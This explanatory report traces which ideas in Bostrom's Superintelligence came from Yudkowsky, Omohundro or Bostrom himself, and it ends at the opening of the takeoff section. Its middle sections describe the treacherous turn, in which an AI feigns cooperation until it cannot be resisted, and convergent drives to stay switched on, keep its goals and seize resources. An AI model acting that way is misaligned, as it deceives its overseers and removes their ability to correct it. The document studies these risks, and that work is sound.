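# Where Bostrom's Superintelligence departs from the Singularity Institute's views on AI risk

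## The book, the Institute and the claim of repackaging

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what could happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, then directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the University of Oxford. The book became a bestseller and introduced a much wider public to the idea that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

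By 2014, an American nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had been promoting the idea for years, mostly through online essays, mailing lists and blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and AI theorist, led its founding in 2000, and it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In this report, "the Institute" on its own means this nonprofit, under either name, and never Bostrom's group at Oxford. At the Institute, Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself.

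Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree on so much that some readers think *Superintelligence* mainly repackages the Institute's ideas in academic form. How much of this claim is true depends on where each idea in the book came from and what Bostrom did with it.

The book has fifteen chapters. In the first two, Bostrom reviews the history of AI and the routes by which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: AI itself, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer), biological improvement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of ordinary minds. Chapter 3 is about the forms a superintelligence could take. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the takeoff, meaning the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and the chance that whoever gets there first could take over the world. Chapters 7 and 8 are about what a superintelligence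 would want and why the default result might be catastrophe. Chapters 9, 10, 12 and 13 are mostly about the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Chapter 11 covers a multipolar outcome, a world in which superintelligence has arrived but no single agent is in control. The last two chapters are about strategy: which technologies to speed up or delay, whether rival projects should work together, and what to do now.

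### Two institutes and one circle of people

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other before either institute existed. In the 1990s both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. The two corresponded often, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter from a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and one of FHI's first hires, came from the same community.

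FHI began in 2005 with a small slice of a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The money was enough for a few people for three years. AI was not the main business at first. As Ough tells it, the early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and a workshop from that period led Sandberg and Bostrom to write a paper on the technology that whole brain emulation would need. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and other dangers, to which Yudkowsky contributed. FHI turned more of its attention to AI only in the early 2010s. *Superintelligence* itself started out as a general book on catastrophic risks, until the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. (FHI closed in April 2024, after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty.)

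The Institute came to AI risk from an attempt to build an AI, whereas Bostrom came to it from enhancement, emulation and the study of extinction. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had dealt with Yudkowsky since the early days, recalls in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) that the Institute's supporters expected Yudkowsky to solve the Friendly AI problem more or less alone, perhaps any day. Over the following years Yudkowsky grew more impressed by how hard the problem was. Bostrom's older interests are a sensible place to look for any material in the book that the Institute lacked.

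Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, belongs in this history alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and in 2008 the two argued there at length about how suddenly AI would advance. Hanson is also the first person Bostrom names in the main text of *Superintelligence* (p. 2), before Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who are better known for predicting a technological "singularity".

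The acknowledgments in *Superintelligence* (p. ix) show that people from the Institute were involved at every stage, from discussion to manuscript preparation. Bostrom writes that ideas had passed in both directions between the unfinished book and a wider conversation, and that the influences were "too many to fully document". Bostrom thanks sixty people for extensive discussions, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, and two former research fellows at the Institute, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon. Bostrom also thanks eleven people for especially detailed comments, including Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Institute at the time. Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, both on the Institute's staff, were among those who helped prepare the manuscript.

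This proves contact but little more. The same sixty names include the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky is not on the list of people who gave detailed comments. That is slight evidence that he was not a silent co-author, though Bostrom had been reading and answering him for some fifteen years and hardly needed his comments.

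Joint papers are better evidence. Bostrom's *CV* lists several publications from just before the book, including "Why we need Friendly AI" (2013), which he wrote with Muehlhauser and whose title uses a term Yudkowsky coined. It also lists two papers with Shulman, one on evolutionary arguments about how hard AI is to build (2012) and one on selecting embryos for intelligence (2014). Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky too, and Ough treats that collaboration as the moment when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

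The Institute produced a reading guide to the finished book rather than treating it as a rival, and an online reading group followed the guide section by section. One of the group's posts, *Superintelligence 5*, covers chapter 3. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a reference page by Yudkowsky and others, describes the book as the "original" book-form introduction to the basics of AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers want. "Original" here refers to the introduction's being in book form, which leaves open who developed the theory.

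### Who makes the claim, and what they mean by it

Goertzel makes the case at greatest length. His 2015 article jointly reviews *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's collected blog posts, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, and one of its headings is "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". Goertzel finds that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas appeared "previously or concurrently" in Yudkowsky's thinking, and that little in the book is conceptually new. He says that Yudkowsky seems to have put forward every one of the "Big Ideas" earlier.

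He also qualifies this verdict in two ways that people who repeat it tend to leave out. His verdict covers only the parts of the book that bear directly on existential risk, by which he means the annihilation of the human race. He admits, too, that it would not be quite fair to describe the book as Yudkowsky's ideas plus Bostrom's writing, because Bostrom "contributed a lot of detailed ideas to his book as well".

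What Goertzel counts as core is a list of six tenets, which he calls a crude summary:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible under known physics.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. People will usually find the path of such a machine very hard to predict.
4. A human-level AI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably end up with other goals.
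5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely pursue goals that have little to do with human values.
6. The human race would quite likely not survive this.

The list is a recognisable summary of the Institute's message around 2010, but it has problems as a summary of Bostrom. The fourth tenet is hard to reconcile with chapter 7, where Bostrom lists "goal-content integrity" (p. 109) among the things that agents of very different kinds would have reason to seek. An agent that wants its goals achieved has a reason to stop those goals from changing. The list also omits emulated brains, economic competition among many AIs, and the order in which technologies should arrive. If those topics don't count as core, it is unsurprising that Bostrom and the Institute share the same core.

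Bostrom's arguments about what superintelligences would want come, according to Goertzel, from "Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky may well have written similar things earlier, but Goertzel's evidence mostly supports that claim rather than the stronger one that Bostrom got the ideas from Yudkowsky. The word "concurrently" weakens the case further, since people were discussing Bostrom's drafts for years before publication. At least one of the book's coinages, "perverse instantiation" (fulfilling the letter of a goal in a way the people who set it would hate), was circulating under Bostrom's name before the book came out.

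The pithiest version of the repackaging claim is a forum comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, who called Bostrom's book "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that June, had argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other thoughtful people in the field. Gwern objected that Yudkowsky had created the field of AI safety and that everyone else's work in it, including Bostrom's book, derived from his. Garfinkel disagreed with Gwern about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserved, but wrote in the same thread that the book "heavily drew on Yudkowsky's work".

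Gwern and Garfinkel were opponents, so their agreement that Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky is some evidence that he did, but it is weaker because the claim helped both of their arguments. Gwern wanted to credit Yudkowsky with the field's growth. Garfinkel wanted to show that the classic arguments for AI risk had assumed a fast takeoff, and a passage from *Superintelligence* helped him show this only if the book could represent Yudkowsky's side. Another commenter in the thread disputed who had borrowed from whom, citing a 1998 mailing-list exchange in which Bostrom did the explaining.

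Gwern also quoted Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who had moved from scepticism about AI risk to overseeing large donations to the field. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing "without much success", only "more clearly and carefully stated". The book's debts were still drawing complaints in 2026, when a personal blog's *Book Review* objected that it relies too heavily on Yudkowsky and a few others, crowding out other important thinkers. The same reviewer credits the book with introducing the "paperclip maximiser", the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal, but Bostrom had already published that example in 2003.

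Gwern, Goertzel and Karnofsky make different claims. Gwern says the ideas began with Yudkowsky and the Institute. Goertzel's main point is that the book contains little that is conceptually new, whoever had the ideas first. Karnofsky credits Bostrom with a real contribution, which is presenting the ideas clearly. Goertzel's point could be true even if Gwern's were false, for example if Bostrom had taken his main ideas from Omohundro, from Hanson and from his own earlier papers. A reader can also admire the book's clarity without believing that clarity was its only contribution.

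The presentation version of the claim is also less dismissive than it sounds. Goertzel compares the book to a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers, who gave a rigorous treatment to arguments about the singularity that Vinge and Kurzweil had made informally. Goertzel thinks that in doing so Chalmers also answered a standard objection, that the word "intelligence" is too vague. Chalmers showed that this vagueness doesn't undermine the argument, so long as some of the abilities the word covers can keep improving through technology.

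Something similar may hold for Bostrom's confidence. Goertzel complains that people at the Institute liked to call disaster highly probable or almost certain, whereas he finds no sentence in the book that plainly calls it probable. He thinks the hedges are a matter of style and that the same belief is still evident. But Bostrom writes in the preface (p. viii) that he placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately, and that he expects many of the book's points to be wrong. If Goertzel is right, Bostrom reached the Institute's conclusion and only worded it more cautiously. If Bostrom meant the hedges, he thinks disaster could easily happen rather than that it almost certainly will, and these different conclusions can support different plans.

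### Sorting the ideas

The ideas in *Superintelligence* have to be judged one at a time, because a single verdict on the whole book hides most of the differences in where they came from. Bostrom borrowed some from the Institute, had published others himself in earlier work, and took others from third parties such as Hanson or Omohundro. The rest were new in 2014. The earliest dated text usually shows where an idea came from.

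Chapter 7, "The superintelligent will", has the same title as an article Bostrom published in 2012, so its contents appear to be his own earlier work. But by 2012 he had been trading ideas with Yudkowsky for well over a decade, so the article's date doesn't settle where the ideas originated. Ideas that developed in conversation between the two may be best described as shared.

Origin is only half of the test. The other, more interesting half is whether the idea changes a conclusion about what is likely to happen or what people should do. A passage on page 2 shows why the two have to be judged separately. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies, and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would mean a doubling about every two weeks. This striking idea comes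 from neither Bostrom nor the Institute. But removing the passage would change none of the book's conclusions, because Bostrom goes on to say (p. 3) that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past growth.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose Bostrom accepted everything the Institute believed about the goals of machines and added only that people can influence which dangerous technology arrives first. The danger would be the same, but the advice to governments and funders would change. One added premise like that would be stronger evidence against the repackaging claim than a dozen new terms.

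The table of contents gives a rough idea of how much of the book is in dispute. Four blocks of it have no obvious counterpart among Goertzel's six tenets:

| Material | Pages | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to superintelligence other than AI (in chapter 2) | 30–49 | 20 |
| Forms of superintelligence (chapter 3) | 52–61 | 10 |
| Multipolar scenarios (chapter 11) | 159–184 | 26 |
| The strategic picture (chapter 14) | 228–254 | 27 |
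| Total | | 83 of 260 |

That is just under a third of the main text. By comparison, the book has a section of about six pages (211–216) on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. Choosing the four blocks already assumes that they are distinct from the Institute's work, which is the point in question, and page counts don't show where an idea came from. The pages on biological routes, for example, include a table of the possible intelligence gains from selecting embryos, a subject on which Bostrom wrote with Shulman, formerly of the Institute. The remaining two thirds of the book may also contain plenty that is new, some of it in a box or an endnote.

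Page count is also a poor measure of importance. Chapters 7 and 8, on what a superintelligence would want and why that might be fatal, are the part of the book closest to Yudkowsky's views. They fill only 22 pages (105–126), but without them Bostrom would have no argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default.

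## Shared ideas about goals, values and default danger

The best evidence for the repackaging claim is in chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence*, which argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and in chapter 13, which discusses what goal its makers should give it. Almost everything in these chapters resembles something Yudkowsky had written by 2009.

### The core argument

Bostrom puts the argument together in little more than a page (pp. 115–116). It has four premises:

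1. The first superintelligence could get so far ahead of everyone else that it alone would shape the future.
2. It could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, so nobody can assume that it would value human welfare.
3. With most final goals, it would have reason to acquire as many resources as possible and to remove threats.
4. Human bodies contain useful atoms, people need many other resources to live, and people might be a threat.

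The conclusion is that human extinction is a plausible default outcome, where "default" means roughly what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. The premise about getting far ahead depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff, so it is separate from the question of what goals an AI would have.

Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have inhuman goals and "would likely" have reason to seek resources. Summaries tend to strengthen his argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, applies the premise about resources to all superintelligent systems, whatever their goals, and concludes that such a system is likely to take control of everything on Earth. Bostrom claims only that resources would be useful for "a wide range" of goals (p. 109), and that extinction could easily follow. That possibility is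 a good reason to prepare, but Bostrom isn't forecasting extinction.

### Intelligence and morality

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's name for the claim that an AI could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky became one of its best-known defenders, but in 1998 he disagreed with it and Bostrom was trying to persuade him.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were arguing on the Extropians' mailing list, in the exchange that a commenter later cited against Gwern. Yudkowsky, then nineteen, thought that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would follow the same reasoning and do it. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently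 intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but not that it would necessarily act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted the makers of a superintelligence to build in strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that put great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this message in a reply on 6 December and called it "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted people to program an AI to look for correct answers rather than to hold a particular set of values, because nobody could foresee where built-in values would lead. He challenged Bostrom to define "human" and said that too rigid a definition might leave people living for unimaginable lengths of time, screaming throughout, forbidden to upload themselves to computers or even to relieve their own boredom. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

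Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms, so its makers had to define a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He accepted that getting this wrong might be fatal. But he thought the outcome Yudkowsky feared was unlikely, and that safeguards could make it even less likely, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision. Even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, he would still do it, because people want to survive. A day later, in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, he told another member of the list that coercion was the wrong approach, and that a superintelligence wouldn't want to hurt people if they chose its values wisely.

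This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's account, in which the ideas begin with Yudkowsky. Two years before the Institute existed, Bostrom was defending part of what became its basic message against Yudkowsky, its future founder. But Yudkowsky had part of it too. His example of the badly defined human is an early case of a goal that goes horribly wrong because a machine follows it literally, a risk Bostrom thought "pretty slim".

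Bostrom's 1998 claim was also narrower than the orthogonality thesis. He drew an old distinction from moral philosophy, between knowing what is good and wanting to do it, but did not yet argue that an intelligent being could want almost anything.

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in the essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* (25 September 2008). He had written about safety well before then. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his long design for a benevolent AI, included an analysis of how AI and human psychology would differ. But in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as something to do just to be sure, and he didn't know whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

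The change came after 2002, through a science fiction story that he never finished. In its plot, a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any mind choosing it. When he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw all three as examples of an "optimization process", which is anything that restricts the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. An AI would be another example, steering the future towards the outcomes that its utility function (the rule by which it scores them) ranked highest, and that function could be anything.

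Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even the year. Still, the essay is good evidence that he didn't simply learn the thesis from Bostrom. He doesn't mention Bostrom in it, and the reasoning he says led him to the idea has little to do with their argument about moral motivation. Bostrom had made the point to him years earlier, apparently without persuading him.

Bostrom's paperclip example had been in print for five years when Yudkowsky published this account. The name "orthogonality thesis" came later, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" along which possible artificial minds can freely vary.

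In the book, Bostrom carefully defends the thesis that an agent could "in principle" have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is (p. 107). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. This definition lets him avoid philosophical disputes such as whether a fully rational being would have to care about morality. If it would, then a superintelligence that maximises paperclips isn't fully rational, but it can still be very good at getting paperclips and is therefore no less dangerous (p. 108).

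An endnote (pp. 279–280) gives a stranger example, from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his life around it.

Bostrom also allows exceptions (p. 107). A very stupid system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long. His account improves on both sides of the 1998 exchange by being more precise, but it doesn't change the practical conclusion Yudkowsky had reached by 2008, that a superintelligence won't be good unless somebody makes it good.

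Bostrom still draws on Yudkowsky in this chapter. He introduces the subject with a long quotation (p. 106) about old pulp magazine covers that show monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed that a giant bug would be attracted to the same things as a man. The quotation comes from "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited.

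### Why most goals make resources useful

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means. If so, even an AI with a harmless but pointless goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, could be a threat.

Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals (pp. 109–114). An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it continues to exist, if it keeps that goal, if it gets better at thinking, if it has better technology, and if it controls more resources. An AI could have these instrumental goals without an instinct for survival or a love of power. Even an AI that placed no value on its own existence would have a reason to stay switched on as long as it had something left to do.

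The claim that a superintelligence would seek unlimited resources needs more argument, since people with modest aims usually seek only modest means. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would have little reason to stop acquiring resources (pp. 113–114). Even if it cared only about events on its home planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to build stronger defences or computers that improved its plans. Acquiring extra resources would also take very little effort. Once it could make space probes that copy themselves, it would need to launch only one successful probe to begin colonising much of the reachable universe.

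Bostrom also qualifies this. An agent might change its own goals if, for example, others would trade only with an agent whose goals they trusted (p. 110). An AI that suspected other powerful AIs might exist would face strategic questions that nobody fully understands (p. 114).

The main source for these ideas is Steve Omohundro. In an endnote (p. 280), Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 "pioneering" and writes that his own treatment differs in some substantial ways, although the underlying idea is the same. One difference is vocabulary. Omohundro wrote of "basic drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word suggested a psychological urge, and gave the example of filling out a tax return, which most adults have good reasons to do but nobody would call a drive.

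Omohundro was a third party, but he presented the 2007 paper at the Singularity Summit, which the Institute ran. Yudkowsky had also reached a similar idea. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he concludes that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers without programs to run and stored energy without a use. This is instrumental convergence without a final goal. His 2008 chapter also includes what became the Institute's best-known line on the subject, to the effect that an AI needn't hate you to have another use for your atoms. Bostrom helped edit that chapter, and he is almost certainly echoing it when he writes of people as "conveniently located atoms" (p. 116).

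Goertzel doubts the whole line of thought. He compares it to a dog predicting that any super-dog will mostly care about sex, meat and running around in fields. He also finds Bostrom's thesis too vague to argue with, because a "wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 0.01%. His most interesting objection is that a struggle among powerful AIs would probably favor those willing to create successors very different from themselves, because an AI that insisted on preserving its identity or its utility function would have fewer designs to choose from.

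Bostrom can accept the point about identity. Software that can copy itself or switch bodies may have no reason to preserve any particular version of itself, so long as something with the same goals carries on (p. 110). Goertzel's point about goals is stronger. If many AIs competed for a long time, those willing to give up their goals for power might well win. But the core argument is about an AI with no serious rivals, which would not face this selection pressure and would still have an ordinary reason to keep its goals.

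### From possible to likely

Goertzel's most important objection is to the step from the goals an AI could have to the goals it will have. He notes that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible "in principle", and that many absurd things are possible in principle. For example, the laws of thermodynamics permit a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about that happening.

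In 2010 he had written an essay against what he called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea". In his 2015 review he breaks the idea into three steps and argues that Bostrom presents it more rigorously than the Institute had, but with no stronger arguments:

1. Many possible minds would be much more powerful than humans and indifferent to them.
2. The powerful AIs that people actually build, or the descendants of those AIs, will be indifferent to humans.
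3. Such AIs will probably do things that are bad for humans.

Goertzel accepts that there are many such possible minds, but he thinks nobody can know what indifferent AIs would do. They might go off somewhere and leave people alone. For him, the main question is whether the AIs that people build will be indifferent. People at the Institute often said that a random mind would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel agrees that it might not, but he argues that a mind humans have engineered and taught is not random.

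This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the orthogonality thesis proves that disaster is likely. Bostrom concludes from the thesis only that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom (p. 115). Someone who expected a superintelligence to do the right thing simply because it was so intelligent, as Yudkowsky did in 1998, has lost that reason for comfort, though they may have others.

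Bostrom also lists ways to predict what an AI will want (p. 108), rather than treating AIs as random draws from all possible minds. If its designers know how to give it a goal, it will have the goal they chose, and if it began as a copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives. To argue that an AI might well have a meaningless goal, and not just that it could, he claims that such a goal, if simple, is much easier to program than a humane one (pp. 107, 116). It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing or justice. A team in a hurry might therefore choose a simple goal because it knows how to program it.

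Goertzel could reply that people don't have to write values into a machine, because they could raise it to share their own. So the disagreement is more about how hard it is to give an AI good goals than about orthogonality. Yudkowsky's influence on the book is easiest to see in its treatment of that difficulty.

### How good goals go wrong

Bostrom's first example of perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the wording of its goal but not what its programmers intended, is the goal "Make us smile" (p. 120). A superintelligence might paralyse people's facial muscles into permanent smiles, because that achieves more smiling than telling jokes does. Forbidding it to interfere with the muscles leaves it free to stimulate the part of the brain that controls them, and changing the goal to happiness leaves it free to put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

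Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also has a smile example. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building what they learned into the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Bostrom co-edited the volume containing the chapter, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

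The two examples involve different mistakes, however, and a project could avoid either one and still make the other. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine learns the wrong concept because its training never distinguished a happy person from a microscopic picture of one. In Bostrom's, the machine has the right concept of a human smile, but the programmers asked for smiles when they wanted what smiles usually indicate.

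In his January 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky explained why patching is such a poor strategy. Human values have many parts, and leaving out even one can ruin nearly everything. In his example, a mind that has every human value but never gets bored might spend the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. Bostrom's most extreme case of perverse instantiation (p. 121) is very similar. An AI whose goal is to make people happy uploads their minds to a computer, records one minute of drugged bliss, and plays it on a loop forever.

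Fragility is a claim about human values, and perverse instantiation is a claim about what happens when a powerful agent pursues a badly chosen goal. The two claims support each other, because if values were simple and robust, programmers could hope to state them correctly after a few attempts. Bostrom makes a related point in chapter 13 (p. 210) about one of the simplest moral theories, that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. A programmer would still have to decide whether two identical copies of a pleasant brain state count twice, and whether pleasure can cancel out pain. He thinks a wrong answer to any one of these questions could be catastrophic. His endnote on this hidden complexity cites a 2009 paper by Shulman and colleagues.

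Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might understand what people meant (p. 121). But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind, so it would care about their intentions only as a means to that goal. Knowing their intentions could help it pretend to care about them. This leads to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn (pp. 116–119), in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once nobody can resist it. Goertzel sees no reason to think this especially likely, and suggests that researchers could study it by experimenting on AIs less intelligent than humans.

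Bostrom describes another kind of failure, "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent causes harm through what it builds to reach its goal (pp. 122–125). An AI trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved in 2014, might turn the solar system into a computer and kill everyone in the process, even though the answer itself would be harmless.

Limiting the goal doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the AI's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, and it has made them and is 99.9999% sure of the count. Counting again would slightly raise its chance of having succeeded, and the AI would give up nothing it cares about. The same is true of the next count, and of building a bigger computer to look for ways it might have miscounted. Bostrom then considers an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. But the first such plan it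 thinks of might be the one that uses everything. These cases answer a proposal that many readers would make, and neither Yudkowsky's chapter nor his essay works through them.

Goertzel grants that perverse instantiation rules out some simplistic AI designs, but he doesn't think we can learn much from it about AI in general. It arises for machines that maximise an explicit utility function. A different sort of system might absorb human values by living and working with people, though he admits that it could still learn the wrong lessons. This is a fair limit on what the examples show, but the general worry remains, because a system that learns its values from experience can acquire the wrong concept, as the machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example does.

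### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can write down human values correctly, one option is to have the AI work them out. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He presented it as an update on what "Friendliness" should mean and clearly thought it provisional, joking that it would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken two days.

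Bostrom's account of CEV (pp. 211–216) runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose whose wishes count. Bostrom suggests that one could start with every adult alive when the AI's creation begins, and let the result decide whether to include anyone else.
2. Estimate what these people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.
3. Act only on what the AI can predict fairly confidently, and only where people's extrapolated wishes broadly agree. It should take less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer everyone towards one vision of the good.
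4. Respect people's wishes about their own wishes. An alcoholic may crave a drink and also want the AI to ignore the craving.
5. Carry out the result, and then hand over to whatever it calls for. This could be a supervising AI, a democratic world government, or nothing at all, in which case the AI would shut itself down.

CEV is appealing partly because the programmers wouldn't be imposing their own morality on everyone else or permanently locking in today's moral mistakes. Bostrom also thinks it might reduce fighting over who builds the first superintelligence, and illustrates this with a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist (p. 215). Neither would be happy with a compromise that let girls go to school until ninth grade. But each believes that people who knew more and thought better would agree with them, so both could accept CEV while expecting their own view to prevail completely.

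Bostrom openly credits Yudkowsky for CEV, naming him in the main text, quoting his definition in full and going through his seven arguments for it. He also notes that CEV has philosophical ancestors (p. 212), including theories that define what is good by what a perfectly informed and impartial observer would judge. Yudkowsky's proposal was therefore partly a new use for an old idea, though Bostrom notes that CEV needn't be a theory of what is good.

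Bostrom adds most by treating CEV as one of a family of approaches he calls "indirect normativity", which give an AI a way to find the right standard instead of the standard itself. He also describes ways CEV could go wrong even if it worked as intended (pp. 216–218). If the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. A group might try to exclude others from the set of people whose wishes count. People's extrapolated wishes might also turn out to be nasty.

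These problems lead Bostrom to an alternative, "moral rightness", in which the AI's goal is to do whatever is morally right, using its superior intelligence to work out what that is (pp. 217–218). This would remove the question of whose wishes count, and would not depend on human goodness. If there turned out to be no moral facts, the AI could fall back on CEV or shut down. Philosophers don't agree on what "morally right" means, but Bostrom doubts that CEV's "more the people we wished we were" is much easier to program. Häggström (2014), a blog series on the book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, has a separate post on this proposal.

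The drawback is that morality might demand too much. If the correct moral theory requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert everything, including us, into machinery that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do. Bostrom therefore considers a weaker version, in which the AI does what humanity's CEV would prefer, so long as this is morally permissible (pp. 218–219). This version wouldn't protect us either if the only permissible act were the morally best one.

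In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted an AI to seek the correct moral answers, whatever the consequences for humans, and Bostrom objected that people shouldn't engineer their own "martyrdom". By 2004 Yudkowsky had moved to a proposal based on what people would want. In 2014 Bostrom seriously considered having an AI seek moral truth, but he had much the same worry as before. The important difference is that Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to care about morality once it understood it, whereas Bostrom assumed that someone would have to give it that goal.

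Yudkowsky proposed CEV as the aim for Friendly AI. Someone persuaded by Bostrom would still think CEV worth studying, but would want to compare it with aims that don't depend on human wishes at all.

### Who had each idea first

On the evidence of dated texts, credit for the shared ideas divides like this:

| Idea | Who has priority | What Bostrom did with it in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Bostrom ahead of Yudkowsky, for the claim that intelligence need not bring moral motivation (1998) | Gave it a precise statement and defended it against philosophical objections |
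| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro (2007 and 2008), with Yudkowsky close behind in print | Dropped the language of drives and set out exceptions |
| Perverse instantiation | Yudkowsky (1998 and 2008) | Named it and separated it from infrastructure profusion |
| Fragility of value | Yudkowsky (2009) | Applied the same worry to simple moral theories |
| CEV | Yudkowsky (2004) | Credited it and compared it with moral rightness and permissibility |

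Goertzel's remark that Yudkowsky had already articulated all the book's big ideas holds up for these five, since Yudkowsky had published some version of each before Bostrom's 2012 article, but only three are mainly his. For this part of the book, the repackaging claim is mostly right that the practical message changed little, but less accurate about where the ideas came from. Bostrom and Yudkowsky influenced each other, and some of the ideas came from outside. Bostrom edited the chapter that contains Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, and Yudkowsky had read Bostrom's case against automatic benevolence a decade before publishing his own.

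## Takeoff speed and the single dominant power

The core argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default depends on the first superintelligence getting far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom defends this premise in chapter 4, on the speed of the takeoff, and chapter 5, on how much power the winner would have. Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about both questions since 2008.

### From human level to superintelligence

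Bostrom defines a takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult of 2014 who has the usual information and tools, and ending when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined (pp. 62–63). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and replace policies that fail. A moderate one lasts months or years, so governments could use existing institutions to address the problem but would have little time to build new ones. A fast takeoff is over in minutes, hours or days, so only earlier preparations would make any difference (p. 64).

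These speeds have nothing to do with how soon human-level AI will arrive. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a few hours.

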